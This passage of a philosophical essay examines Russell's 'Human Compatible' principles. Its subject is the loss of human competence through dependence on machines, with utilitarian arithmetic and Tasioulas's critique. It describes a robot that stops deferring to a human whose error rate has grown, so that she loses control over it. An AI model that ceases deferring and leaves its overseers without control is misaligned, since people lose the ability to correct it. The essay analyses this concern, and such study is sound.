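Russell worries about something similar near the end of *Human Compatible*. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones knew, and he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this teaching and learning. If machines can run civilization for us, we lose the practical reason to keep passing on that knowledge. He mentions E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend on a machine for everything and no longer understand how it works.

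The first principle can account for part of this worry. Suppose 1,000 people each gain 10 units by leaving all difficult subjects to machines, but each would lose 30 if nobody still understood those subjects. Each person does best if others do the studying. A machine that added up their preferences would compare a total gain of 10,000 with a loss of 30,000 and help them preserve the knowledge. It could also respect one person's wish to stay capable. Russell describes a parent who could easily tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to, and Harriet's robot could leave some of the cooking to her for the same reason.

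Lost competence would also weaken the second principle. The very unsure robot in the first hotel example had reason to defer to Harriet only while she erred less than about 31 percent of the time. If years of dependence push her error rate above that, the robot stops asking, and she no longer has any control over it even though it is still maximizing her expected utility.

The first principle can't account for the worry once people stop minding. Suppose that in a few generations nobody can read a map, set a broken bone or defend a neighbour in court, and everyone is content. Many people alive today would dislike this, and their preferences count. But if 8 billion of them each lose 5 units, and 10 billion contented people in each of the next ten generations each gain 1, the total rises by 60 billion units, and the principle implies that the machine should let it happen. Tasioulas could say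 that these later people would live worse lives, because machines would do for them most of what makes a life worthwhile.

Russell seems to agree. He thinks the remedy is probably cultural rather than technical, and he calls for a movement to reshape people's ideals and preferences towards autonomy and ability and away from dependence. This is a claim about what people should prefer, and Tasioulas complains that the book raises that question only in its last few pages. The three principles give a machine no reason to support such a movement unless people already want it. Russell would presumably say that people should lead the movement themselves, but he also suggests that we might need help from superintelligent machines. A machine that helped would be changing what people want, and it couldn't rely only on their existing preferences to decide which changes were improvements.
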